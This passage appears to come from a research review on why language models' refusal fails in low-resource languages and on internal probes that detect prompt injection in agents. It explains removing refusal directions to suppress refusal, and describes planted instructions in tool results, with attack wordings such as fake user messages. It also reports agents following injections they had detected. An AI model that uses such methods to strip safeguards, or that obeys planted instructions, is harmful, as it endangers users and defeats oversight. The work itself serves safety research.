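The method depends on the model refusing harmful prompts. Suppose a model's activations shift 10 units along one axis whenever it is about to refuse, and 3 units along a perpendicular axis whenever the topic is harmful, whether or not it refuses. If it refuses 95% of harmful prompts and no harmless ones, the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts is (9.5, 3), which has a cosine of 0.95 with the refusal axis. If it refuses only 8% of harmful prompts, the difference is (0.8, 3) and the cosine is 0.26. The resulting direction then mostly represents harmful topics, and removing it has little effect on refusal in any language.

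Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by discarding harmful prompts that the model seems likely to answer, judging by the probable first word of its reply. This leaves very few prompts for languages in which the model rarely refuses. Aziz and colleagues report that PolyRefuse has 260 harmful training prompts per language. The procedure normally samples 128 of those that remain after filtering, but at Tajik's refusal rate only about 21 would remain. Noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so it would be about 2.5 times as large with 21 prompts as with 128.

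Noise does not fully explain these results, because removing a weak or random direction should leave compliance roughly unchanged. Removing the Bashkir direction instead made the model refuse more often in both Bashkir and Tajik. The direction must therefore have captured something that affects the replies, though the experiment doesn't show what.

How well a refusal direction transfers may also depend on the layer. At layer 30, which works best for English and Belarusian, Ivanova found that the Bashkir and English directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01. But the Bashkir signal is most similar to the English direction around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal around layers 20 to 25. A usable direction might exist at those layers, but Ivanova did not test whether steering there works better.

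### Why similar directions need not mean similar behaviour

Cosine similarity cannot fully predict transfer, because it is symmetric and transfer is not. At layer 30, the cosine between the English and Bashkir directions is close to zero. Yet removing the English direction eliminated 81% of the remaining refusals in Bashkir, while removing the Bashkir direction had no measurable effect in English. This is probably because removing a direction works only if later layers use it to produce a refusal. The English direction comes from prompts that the model nearly always refuses, so it is a good estimate of the signal those layers use. The model rarely refuses Bashkir prompts, but when it does, it seems to use the same signal, even though the average difference between harmful and harmless Bashkir prompts hardly contains it.

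Different directions can also have the same effect within one language. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of requests that are too vague. Each category has its own direction, but steering with any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, cites Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal. A low cosine similarity between the refusal directions of two languages is therefore weak evidence that the model uses separate mechanisms for them.

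Kompella and Mahajan found that Sarvam-30B refuses unevenly across languages even though its harmfulness directions are nearly parallel, so a high cosine similarity does not guarantee equal refusal either.

The angle between directions also varies widely between studies. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* compares English with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At layer 16, the cosines lay between −0.15 and 0.14, except for Swahili in Llama, which reached 0.46. Native speakers had corrected the translations, so poor translation is a less likely explanation for the low cosines than it is for Yoruba in PolyRefuse. But the main comparison used the same layer for every model, and Ivanova's results suggest that the best match may be at a different layer. The study also did not alter any internal states, so it can't show whether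 an English direction would work in these languages. *When Safety Speaks a Language*, which examines sparse features in eight other languages, concludes that safety signals are more universal in some models than in others.

In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) steered models in African languages using a direction computed from English prompts, adding just enough of it to bring each hidden state up to a set level along that direction. In Llama-3.1-70B, the share of harmful prompts refused rose by 96 to 100 percentage points in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala (a Nigerian language with about two million speakers). Faruna did not measure how often that model refused harmless prompts with steering.

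Faruna's results need more caution than those of Wang and colleagues. In the smaller models, most of the "refusals" that he checked by hand were replies in which the model was unsure of the language. Faruna also reports that steering fails in Arabic, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it reduced compliance across their languages, including Arabic. Even before steering, Qwen2.5-7B refused 11% of harmful Arabic prompts in Faruna's test and about 84% in theirs, so the prompts or the ways of counting refusals must differ greatly. One of Faruna's tables also lists an impossible 21-point gain in Arabic for a model that already refused 90%.

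In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety*, the cosine between the English and Hausa refusal directions in Qwen2.5 was only 0.03, so harmful and harmless Hausa prompts hardly differed along the English direction. Shifting all of the model's hidden states along that direction towards refusal should therefore make it refuse both kinds of prompt. At the highest strength Faruna tested on Qwen2.5-7B, refusal of harmful Hausa prompts rose from 4% to 55%, and the model also refused half of the harmless ones.

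## Why refusal still fails in some languages: harm not recognised, or recognised and not acted on

When a model answers harmful requests in Bashkir or Yoruba, its internal states may barely differ between harmful and harmless requests in that language, which is a recognition failure. Or the states may differ but the model answers anyway, which is an action failure. An action failure is an example of the knowledge-action gap, which also occurs with prompt injection.

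Suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt's harmfulness score, meaning how far the model's internal state lies along the harmfulness direction, is above 5. Harmful English prompts score 8. In a low-resource language, harmful prompts score 4 and harmless ones score 1. A probe can separate these two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, yet the model refuses none of the harmful prompts. Adding 2 to every score in that language would fix this, because harmful prompts would then score 6, above the threshold, and harmless ones would score 3, still below it.

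In a recognition failure, harmful and harmless prompts might both score 1. The AUROC would then be 0.5, and raising the scores enough to make the model refuse the harmful prompts would make it refuse the harmless ones too. The model can also recognise harm but fail to act on it at a later step. If harmful prompts scored 8 in both languages, but the layers that produce a refusal responded only to English text, raising the score further would not make the model refuse in the other language.

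### Scores that separate prompts but fall short

Aziz and colleagues make the most detailed case that models recognise harm but fail to act on it, using 23 languages and three models. The average refusal rate fell from 87.9% to 43.9%, but the size of the fall varied widely between models. The rate fell from 94.5% to 70.3% for Gemma-2-9B, from 83.5% to 32.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 85.6% to 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

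The researchers computed one harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages. Removing it at a middle layer cut refusal in those languages to almost zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models, so the direction affects their behaviour. The researchers then used it to score prompts in the other languages. The AUROC was well above chance in all of them, including some in which the model rarely refused, and above 0.85 in most. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average, as in the invented example.

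A cut-off chosen on prompts in high-resource languages often worked badly in low-resource languages, especially for Qwen and Llama. Choosing a new cut-off from one or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language often improved the classification. With so few examples, this usually worked better than computing a new direction from the target language.

Aziz and colleagues built a repair on this result:

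1. They computed a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and reduced these to a set of ten perpendicular directions.
2. They trained a classifier on the prompts' positions along those directions, adding 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language to the high-resource data.
3. While the model wrote its reply, they added the shared harmfulness direction if the classifier had labelled the prompt harmful, and removed it if the label was harmless.

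The researchers measured success by selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. The table gives averages over six low-resource languages and three models. CAST and AdaSteer are earlier steering methods that the researchers adapted to the same training examples.

| | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
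| No intervention | 43.9 | 9.9 | 34.0 |
| Aziz and colleagues' method | 67.2 | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9 | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6 | 52.8 | 6.8 |

CAST was therefore no better than leaving the models alone, and AdaSteer was much worse. In Llama, the new method also depended on the examples from the target language. Without them, selectivity fell from 26.6 to 19.0 in Llama, though it still rose in Qwen and Gemma.

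The repair shows that the states contain usable information about harm and that the models can refuse when the direction is added. It doesn't prove that a badly placed cut-off inside the model is the whole problem, because a separate classifier decides when to add the direction. The remaining failures differ between models. Of the harmful prompts that Gemma still answered, the classifier had missed 94%. For Qwen, the classifier had flagged 68% of such prompts, but the model didn't refuse them even with the direction added. For Llama, the classifier had missed about half and flagged the other half.

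Amharic in Qwen is the most extreme case. The classifier flagged 84% of harmful prompts, but 52% of all harmful prompts were flagged and still not refused. Some of these replies may not be harmful, because the automatic judge counted any garbled or wrong-language reply as a failure to refuse. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports that native speakers found severe script corruption in Qwen2.5's Amharic output, so the model may be unable to write a readable refusal in Amharic.

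### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, because models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, at least in English. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed tokens that a chat template adds to end the user's turn. At the end of the instruction, states grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, but at the end of the prompt they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. The end-of-prompt states for harmful instructions that the model accepted therefore lay among those for harmless instructions.

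Adding a direction from either point can make a model refuse a harmless instruction. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No" for harmless instructions. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

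The second result is ambiguous, because a direction that makes refusal words more likely might also make "No" more likely without affecting the model's judgement. When a reader raised a similar point, the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may simply elicit refusal words. But the two directions clearly have different effects. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a similar separation in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, where the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only 0.16.

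Kompella and Mahajan looked for this separation in Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The researchers translated 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmless counterpart, into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

At layer 11 of 19, the harmfulness directions in English and the Indian languages have a cosine similarity of about 0.90. A probe identified the prompt's language 99.6% of the time at layer 1 but only 40% of the time at layer 11, compared with 17% for guessing. The middle of the model therefore represents harm in much the same way across languages, but represents the language itself less clearly than layer 1 does.

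Kompella and Mahajan calculated a refusal direction by subtracting the average state in replies that complied from the average in replies that refused. This direction was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10, and its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. They conclude that Sarvam detects harm in a way that is shared across languages, and that the gap between languages arises later, when it turns this detection into a refusal.

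Their steering experiment partly supports this conclusion. They added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 each time the model generated a token, which is close to adding 2 to every score in the invented example. Sarvam then refused 65% of the harmful Indian-language prompts that it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful prompts. The much larger effect of the harmfulness direction on harmful prompts than on harmless ones is strong evidence that the model distinguishes between them in these languages.

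The same result is evidence against a failure in the later layers, which produce refusals, as the main cause. If those layers did not work in Hindi or Tamil, strengthening an earlier signal should not have restored so many refusals. A simpler explanation is that the harm signal is too weak in these languages, where the gap between harmful and harmless prompts is only about 60 to 70% as large as in English.

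Adding the direction in a single pass made a refusal more likely at layer 10, but the effect had disappeared by the last layer. The addition had to be repeated at every token, which suggests that whether Sarvam refuses is determined while it generates text. Sarvam writes out its reasoning before it answers, and 90 to 95% of the characters in that reasoning are basic Latin, even when the prompt is in an Indian language. Reasoning in English therefore doesn't guarantee that the model refuses as it would for an English prompt.

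### Do different languages use different experts?

Kompella and Mahajan propose that the late step fails in some languages because it uses different experts than in English. For each language, they listed the ten experts at each layer whose use was most closely related to whether a prompt was harmful. At layer 11, the average Jaccard index between the English list and the Indian-language lists was 0.43, or about six shared experts out of ten. At layer 18, it was 0.03, about what random lists would give.

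Such a fall may have little to do with harm. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that experts in the middle layers serve many languages, while those in early and late layers are more specialised. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern for English, Chinese and Arabic. Late layers have to produce text in a particular language, so we should expect some separation there whatever the prompt is about.

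Kompella and Mahajan reply that experts related to the category of harm still overlap at layer 18, with an index of 0.12. But in lists of ten, that is about two shared experts instead of fewer than one. They also did not check whether sending Hindi prompts through the English experts improves refusal, so the proposal remains untested.

They did find another way to increase refusal late in the model. Sarvam's last attention component reduces refusal, and halving its output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered. The model then refused only one of 35 harmless prompts, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by 9%. Strengthening the experts that increase refusal damaged the model's writing much more.

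Some of these findings also hold in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model. It answered 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7% in English. The overlap between experts again peaked in the middle and fell to chance by the end, and an attention component again worked against a late expert component that pushed towards refusal. But strengthening the experts raised refusal only to 59% before the text broke down. Kompella and Mahajan also describe the right angle between harm and refusal as specific to the model. They could not test whether refusal builds up during generation, because the version of Qwen3 they used does not write out its reasoning.

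### Evidence that recognition fails

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from four African languages. Besides correcting the translated prompts, native speakers wrote versions better suited to local usage. The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction r (harmful minus safe) for each language and measured how much of the English one it retained:

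retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English).

A language with the same direction as English but half the length would score 50%. The highest score was 27%, for Swahili in Llama-3.1-8B. Every other combination of language and model scored below 10%, and several scores were negative. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, Hausa scored 1.0% and Twi scored 8.6%.

However, the source of the safe prompts varied by language. The English ones came from a dataset about prompt safety, the Twi ones from parallel English and Twi texts, and the others from general collections of instructions. The subtraction therefore captures differences between datasets as well as harm. Suppose harm moves the state by (3, 0) in both English and Twi, but the choice of safe Twi texts adds (−2, 6). The Twi result is then (1, 6), and its cosine similarity with English is 0.16 instead of 1, even though both languages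 represent harm identically.

This problem also affects the comparison between literal and culturally adapted prompts. Within each language, the directions for the two versions had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, which the researchers take as a sign that the versions are close in meaning. But the researchers subtracted the same average safe state from both, so any difference between datasets would make the two directions look alike.

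Adapting prompts to the local culture had no consistent effect. In Llama, Swahili retained 27.3% of the English signal with literal prompts and 27.7% with adapted ones, while in Qwen the share for Twi fell from 8.6% to 6.6%. Some adaptations were small. In one Swahili request for help opening a fake bank account, only the word for "fake" changed. The test therefore provides little evidence about harms that exist only in a particular culture. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) argues that safety transfers especially badly to those harms, because recognising them depends on how much the model knows about the culture.

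Aziz and colleagues tested this kind of harm with IndoSafety, a set of prompts in two forms of Indonesian and three regional languages, including Javanese and Sundanese. Their classifiers missed only 2 to 3% of the 1,316 prompts about regional sensitivities. After steering, Gemma still failed to refuse 8% of the prompts that the classifier had flagged, Qwen 39% and Llama 50%.

The low miss rates may make the classifiers look better than they are, though, because IndoSafety has no harmless prompts of its own. The researchers instead used translations of everyday instructions, which are easy to tell apart from questions about separatism or religious tensions.

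The behavioural evidence in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety* is also hard to interpret. The models gave an average probability of about 1% to a list of standard refusal phrases, but the results include no English figure for comparison. The study cites Mistral-7B's reply to a Swahili request for a buyer of stolen goods as a clear case of a model understanding a request and complying. But according to the note beside the example, the model failed to understand one version of the request and had a limited understanding of the other.

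### Failures at both stages

*Minionese* avoids mismatched datasets by pairing each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of similar length and structure, and translates both into 17 languages. For example, a request for a letter "inciting violence or harm" becomes one for a letter "encouraging peace and support". The models are Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

The researchers trained a separate probe for harmfulness in each language. The AUROC was at least 0.85 in high- and medium-resource languages and in Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili. Swahili is the clearest sign that models can recognise harm without acting on it, because Qwen answered 96% of harmful Swahili prompts and Aya 95%. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUROC approached chance in the late layers, which suggests that the models failed to recognise the harm.

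The study classifies failures by assuming that a model refuses when its state lies far enough along the English refusal direction. Most failures were mixed, with some harm signal but too little along that direction. A few, in the lowest-resource languages, were purely failures to recognise harm. The study found no case in which a model had an adequate harm signal and then suppressed the refusal. But this classification depends on a fixed cut-off of 0.95, and the researchers did not alter any states to check whether crossing it leads to a refusal.

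*Minionese* also reports that the directions its probes use differ widely between languages. They were 40 to 65 degrees from the English directions even for high-resource languages, and 85 to 90 degrees for the lowest-resource group. Kompella and Mahajan's cosine of 0.90 corresponds to only 26 degrees. Much of the difference between the two results may come from the method. A probe trained on 770 prompts has thousands of weights, and many different sets of weights can separate the same prompts. Two probes can therefore point in quite different directions even if harm changes the model's states in the same way in both languages. Directions computed from averages are less sensitive to this problem.

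### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, dispute Aziz and colleagues' conclusion. The harmless prompts in the earlier study were everyday instructions, which differ from harmful ones in topic and style. A probe could separate the two by detecting words about weapons or crime, whether or not the model had recognised the request as harmful.

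Balani and Panda trained probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages. In the easy version, the harmless prompts were everyday instructions. The hard version used XSTest, a dataset in which safe prompts resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The paper's description mistakenly makes both halves of XSTest sound safe, but its counts match the dataset's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts. The length of a prompt alone gave an AUROC of 0.69 in the easy version and 0.53 in the hard one. The probes' results included:

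| AUROC of an English probe | English | Hindi | Telugu | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, easy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard | 0.997 | 0.931 | 0.791 | 0.786 | 0.561 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, easy | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.983 | 0.912 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, hard | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.804 | 0.767 | 0.547 |

Changing the cut-off can't improve an AUROC of 0.56. High scores on easy comparisons therefore don't show that a model recognises harm in Amharic as it does in English. The best layers for the easy version were also much earlier (layer 3 of 32 in Aya, compared with layer 20 for the hard version), which suggests the easy probe relies on simpler cues.

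Three features of the experiment leave room for another explanation, and the first is translation. If a translator renders "kill a process" with a verb that applies only to living things, the Amharic prompt may no longer be clearly safe. Balani and Panda checked translation quality by translating the prompts back into English. Telugu and Vietnamese scored about the same on this check, although the AUROC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and 0.02 in Vietnamese. But translating back could restore the English word "kill" and hide this kind of error.

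Another is that the probe reads the state at the last token of the prompt, after the chat template, where Zhao and colleagues found that states group by refusal and not by harmfulness. The English probe may have learned to separate prompts the model will refuse from those it will answer. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, Qwen refused only 4.4% of harmful Amharic prompts, so such a probe would have little to detect even if the model had recognised the harm at an earlier token.

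Finally, the probe was trained only on English examples. A probe trained on Amharic versions of XSTest might find a signal along other directions. In that case, a monitor trained in English would still work poorly on Amharic, but not because the model had failed to recognise harm.

The cause of the decline is also uncertain. The decline was larger in languages whose words the model splits into many tokens, and once the researchers accounted for this and for translation quality, the effect of resource level was no longer statistically significant. With only nine languages, they could not separate the effect of resource level from that of token splitting. Hindi is an exception, because Qwen splits it into slightly more tokens per English word than Amharic, yet its AUROC fell by only 0.07.

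### Why the studies disagree

The studies mostly use similar models, and Qwen2.5-7B appears in four of the five. Their languages and comparisons differ more:

| | Lower-resource languages | Harmless prompts | Source of the probe or direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba | Everyday instructions | Ten high-resource languages |
| Kompella and Mahajan | Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil, Malayalam | Harmless twins | Each language |
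| *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety* | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili | Texts from other datasets | English and each language |
| *Minionese* | Hindi, Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu and others | Harmless twins | Each language |
| Balani and Panda | Telugu, Swahili, Amharic | Safe prompts that sound unsafe | English |

For Hindi, the results largely agree. An English probe separates even the difficult prompts well, and steering Sarvam in Indian languages makes it refuse harmful prompts without refusing many harmless ones. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, Qwen refused 66% of harmful Hindi prompts, Llama 67% and Gemma 93%. When the models fail to refuse, it is mainly because they don't act on harm they have recognised, and moderately correcting the signal's strength could prevent many of these failures.

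The evidence on Swahili is mixed. Probes trained in Swahili can separate harmful prompts from their harmless counterparts, but the counterparts in *Minionese* contain different words, such as "peace" instead of "violence", so the probes may be detecting vocabulary. An English probe does noticeably worse when the harmful and harmless prompts use similar words. For Amharic and Yoruba, there are signs of both failures. Qwen's states contain enough information for Aziz and colleagues' method to improve its selectivity in both languages, but the signal is weak or depends on easy comparisons, and strengthening it often fails to produce a refusal in Amharic. Harmful and harmless prompts can also be poorly separated in other low-resource languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* reports a silhouette score of 0.356 for English and 0.046 for Bashkir.

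How well a model knows a language may determine which failure occurs. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to detect harmful requests from a middle layer of Qwen2.5 models, using English, Chinese and Korean. The classifier was more accurate in Swahili for models that scored higher on a general knowledge test in Swahili, though the gains were smaller once that score was high. The researchers fitted a three-parameter curve to only one family of models, so its exact shape means little, but the trend suggests that models recognise harmful requests better as they learn the language.

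Refusal in the same language can therefore fail in one model and not in another. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, Gemma refused 86% of harmful Swahili prompts and 1% of harmless ones, while Qwen refused 23% of the harmful prompts and 9% of the harmless ones. In Amharic, Gemma refused 73% of harmful prompts and 14% of harmless ones, while Qwen refused slightly fewer harmful prompts (4.4%) than harmless ones (5.4%).

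## Probes that detect prompt injection, and whether they work in a second language

A probe for harmful requests could miss a prompt injection in any language, because the injected instruction doesn't have to ask for anything harmful. Researchers have therefore looked for a different signal in models' internal states that appears when a model reads an instruction in text it was only supposed to process.

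### Early detectors

In *Get my drift?* (2024), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues compared a model's internal state before and after it read outside text. They recorded the state at the last token when the prompt contained only the user's task (h_task), recorded it again after adding a retrieved paragraph (h_full), and trained a linear probe on the difference:

Δ = h_full − h_task.

The subtraction removes much of what is specific to the user's task. The training data contained ordinary extra instructions, such as trivia questions, hidden in paragraphs of reference text. The test data contained coding tasks, malicious requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). In six models, from Phi-3 3.8B to Llama-3 70B, the AUROC was at least 0.99 at the best layer.

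They also tested whether the probe could distinguish an instruction from a question. Some paragraphs contained a request such as "please answer: what's the capital of France?", while the clean ones included the same question and its answer as part of the text. In Phi-3 3.8B, the probe barely beat chance at layer 7 (AUROC 0.58) but separated the two types almost perfectly at layer 23 (0.997).

Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Attention Tracker* that an injection shifts the attention of certain heads from the original instruction to the planted one. Their detector averages these heads' attention to the original instruction and flags an injection when the average is low. Its AUROC was 0.97 or higher on two datasets and five models of up to 9 billion parameters.

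The method does much worse with AI agents, which call tools and read the results over many steps. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the emails, files and bank records of a simulated assistant. Its average AUROC fell to 0.57, and they attribute the drop to long, structured tool results.

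A third kind of detector trains a classifier directly on the residual stream, without comparing two states. Kawasaki and Lee's version scored 0.91 on AgentDojo when they trained it on that dataset, but only 0.54 to 0.59 when they trained it on one of three others. They had only 51 AgentDojo samples and used only the last layer, but the drop suggests that such a classifier can learn features specific to its training dataset instead of a general sign of injection. Neither Kawasaki and Lee nor Hung and colleagues report results by language.

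### Eight models and 92 attack settings

Dong and colleagues also used AgentDojo, but with far more data and eight open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-2B to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3. They combined four environments (banking, workplace chat, travel and office work), four system prompts and six attack wordings into 92 valid settings. One wording is "TODO:" followed by the attacker's goal, and another is a fake message from the user. They planned 61,608 runs for each model except Kimi-K3, which they tested on fewer settings.

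Each point at which the agent is about to respond is one example, and it is positive if the latest tool result contains planted text. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the file contains a planted instruction. The example before the agent opens the file is negative, and the example just after it reads the file is positive. If the next tool call returns an account balance with no planted text, the example after that call is negative. In the full sets of runs, 13 to 23% of examples were positive.

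The probe reads the internal state at the formatting tokens that open the assistant's turn, before the model writes anything. Dong and colleagues trained it on eight settings and tested it on 16 others with new environments, system prompts and attack wordings. The AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.934 in Qwen3.5-9B to 0.979 in Qwen3.5-2B, while random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the test settings to choose the best layer. The best layer was layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B and layer 92 of 93 in Kimi-K3.

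In Qwen3-8B, probes for exposure to a prompt injection, applied to the model's internal state before it replied, scored 0.96 to 0.98 on unseen settings. Probes trained to predict whether the attack would succeed scored lower, at 0.83 to 0.89.

### The Chinese version

To test whether probes transfer between languages, Dong and colleagues translated AgentDojo's user-facing text and tool content into Chinese but kept the structure of its tasks, tools and injections. They ran Qwen3-8B on both versions and trained probes on 32,148 English examples, 27,791 Chinese examples, or both. Each test set had about 31,000 examples from the 16 unseen settings.

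| Probe trained on | Layer | AUROC on English runs | AUROC on Chinese runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25 | 0.975 | 0.940 |
| Chinese | 25 | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| Both | 34 | 0.972 | 0.981 |

The probes transfer well between English and Chinese, but each is less accurate in the other language. On Chinese runs, the English probe misranks 6.0% of positive-negative pairs, compared with 2.4% for the Chinese probe. On English runs, the Chinese probe misranks 4.7%, compared with 2.5% for the English probe. Some of this gap may not come from language, because Qwen3-8B also acted differently in the two versions. As a result, 12% of the 23,654 matched examples had a different label in Chinese.

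The result also depends on the layer. Dong and colleagues chose layer 25 because it gave the best average over the two directions of transfer, but calculating that average requires labelled examples in both languages. A developer with only English examples would probably choose layer 34, where the English probe does best on English runs.

Probes trained on Chinese transferred to English better than the reverse in 31 of 36 layers, with the largest gaps around layers 16 to 21. Transfer from English to Chinese peaked at layer 2 and was less stable in the middle layers. This is surprising, because experiments on word meanings and toxic text find that languages share the most in the middle of the model. The paper doesn't explain the asymmetry. It may be that the Chinese runs still contained some English, such as email addresses and perhaps tool names, so the Chinese probe was trained on mixed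 text while the English probe was trained on almost no Chinese.

Transfer from English to Chinese is stronger evidence of a shared signal than the success of a probe trained on both languages. Suppose a model's state is two numbers, and an injection raises the first in English and the second in Chinese. A probe with weights (1, 1) adds the two numbers, so it works in both languages even though they share no signal. A probe trained only on English, with weights (1, 0), reads just the first number and would fail in Chinese. Qwen3-8B's English probe didn't fail in Chinese, so the two languages must share some signal that a probe can read.

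### What the signal might be

That signal may not be specific to injections. Every run used for training had an attack planted somewhere, so the negative examples are mostly points at which the agent had just read something else, or nothing at all, and seldom clean versions of the same email or file. A probe could therefore score well partly by detecting that the model has just read free text written by someone else, and this cue would remain if the benchmark were translated. This is probably not the whole explanation, because in runs without any attack, a defence triggered by the probe caused less disruption than one that was always on. The probe therefore can't have been firing after every tool result.

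The "unseen" attack wordings also overlap with the training data more than the term suggests. One of the two training wordings is the fake user message with a few lines in front. The test settings include the same message without those lines, and again with tool instructions added. Tests on other material are more reassuring. The English probe for Qwen3-8B reached 0.965 on examples from two other agent benchmarks. It reached 0.999 on injections that another language model had rewritten until they succeeded, for example by disguising a command as a "pending action" in a contact record. Dong and colleagues ran these tests only in English.

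*DriftNet* (2026), which detects injections from an agent's logged actions, cites a study warning that near-perfect probe scores can come from such irrelevant correlations. Dong and colleagues respond that the gap between training and test scores narrows as the training set grows. But this gap reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut works in the training settings and fails in the test settings. A shortcut common to all of AgentDojo would raise both scores.

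The formatting tokens are also the same in both languages. They appear in both positive and negative examples, so they can't separate the two, but they may make transfer easier by giving the model a fixed place to gather information about the text it has read. A probe that read the model's state at the planted text would have to work on different tokens in each language.

Dong and colleagues also investigated what the probes respond to. They had each model choose between opposite statements, such as that prompt-injection risk was present or absent, and measured how closely its choices followed the probe's scores and the true labels. In Qwen3-8B, the best match among 128 statements was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. In Gemma-4-31B, it was that injected instructions might be influencing the planned response. The statement that prompt-injection risk was present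 ranked between 3rd and 87th, depending on the model. These results are correlations, and nobody has tested whether the same statements rank highest in the Chinese runs.

Even if the signal is specific to injections, the result covers only two high-resource languages in one small model from a Chinese company. Balani and Panda's English probe for harmful requests worked far better in Hindi than in Amharic, so transfer to Chinese is weak evidence of transfer to Yoruba. Dong and colleagues showed that the same probe works in English and Chinese, but they didn't compare the two languages' directions to see whether they match. They also didn't add or remove either direction while the model ran, which would have tested whether the directions have the same effect.

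### Injections in a different language from the page

In the Chinese version of AgentDojo, both the planted instruction and the text around it are in Chinese. On the live websites that Chen and colleagues collected, the planted instruction shared no language with the surrounding text in about a quarter of cases.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested mixed-language text by translating 100 trivia questions, each introduced by "please answer the following", into German, French, Italian, Spanish and Arabic, and inserting them into English text. Instead of the linear probe, they used a small network trained to measure how far the model's state had moved from the user's original task. In Mixtral 8x7B, the average distance was 0.55 for clean text, 1.35 for English injections and 1.20 for translated ones, with standard deviations of 0.19, 0.17 and 0.24. If the distances were normally distributed, the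 AUROC for separating injected from clean text would be about 0.98 for translated injections and above 0.99 for English ones.

The average could hide a weaker result in one language, such as Arabic. The test also included no English paragraphs with a harmless sentence in another language, so the network may have reacted partly to the change of language. If so, a detector based on it would raise false alarms on ordinary bilingual pages. The most common mixture on live websites is the reverse of the one tested, with English instructions on a non-English page.

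The researchers used a second test set of about 13,000 examples that included multilingual documents and instructions, very long texts, unusual encodings and tool use. A probe on Phi-3 14B reached an AUROC of 0.934 on this set, and 0.989 after retraining on similar data. Prompt Guard, a text classifier from Meta, reached 0.728. The researchers did not break down the results by language, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the multilingual examples.

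### Detecting an injection without resisting it

A probe on Qwen3-8B can detect almost perfectly whether the model has read planted text, but attacks still succeeded in 24.1% of the English runs in which it had. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge-action gap, similar to the one in refusal.

The signal seems to come from the original training on text rather than from assistant training. Dong and colleagues fed the same conversations, as plain text, to the base versions of two models. Probes reached 0.964 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 0.945 in Qwen3.5-9B-Base, both higher than the 0.934 in the assistant-trained Qwen3.5-9B. This may help probes work in other languages, because base models learn from text in many languages, while much safety training is in English. But it also makes the signal less likely to represent a lack of authority, since models learn the instruction hierarchy during later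 training.

To see where the finished model goes wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify Qwen3-8B's written reasoning and next action at 634 points where the probe had correctly detected an injection. In 30.9% of cases, the risk was absent from the reasoning. In 47.0%, the reasoning included the risk, but the model didn't successfully defend against the injection at that step. In the remaining 22.1%, the model recognised the risk and acted safely.

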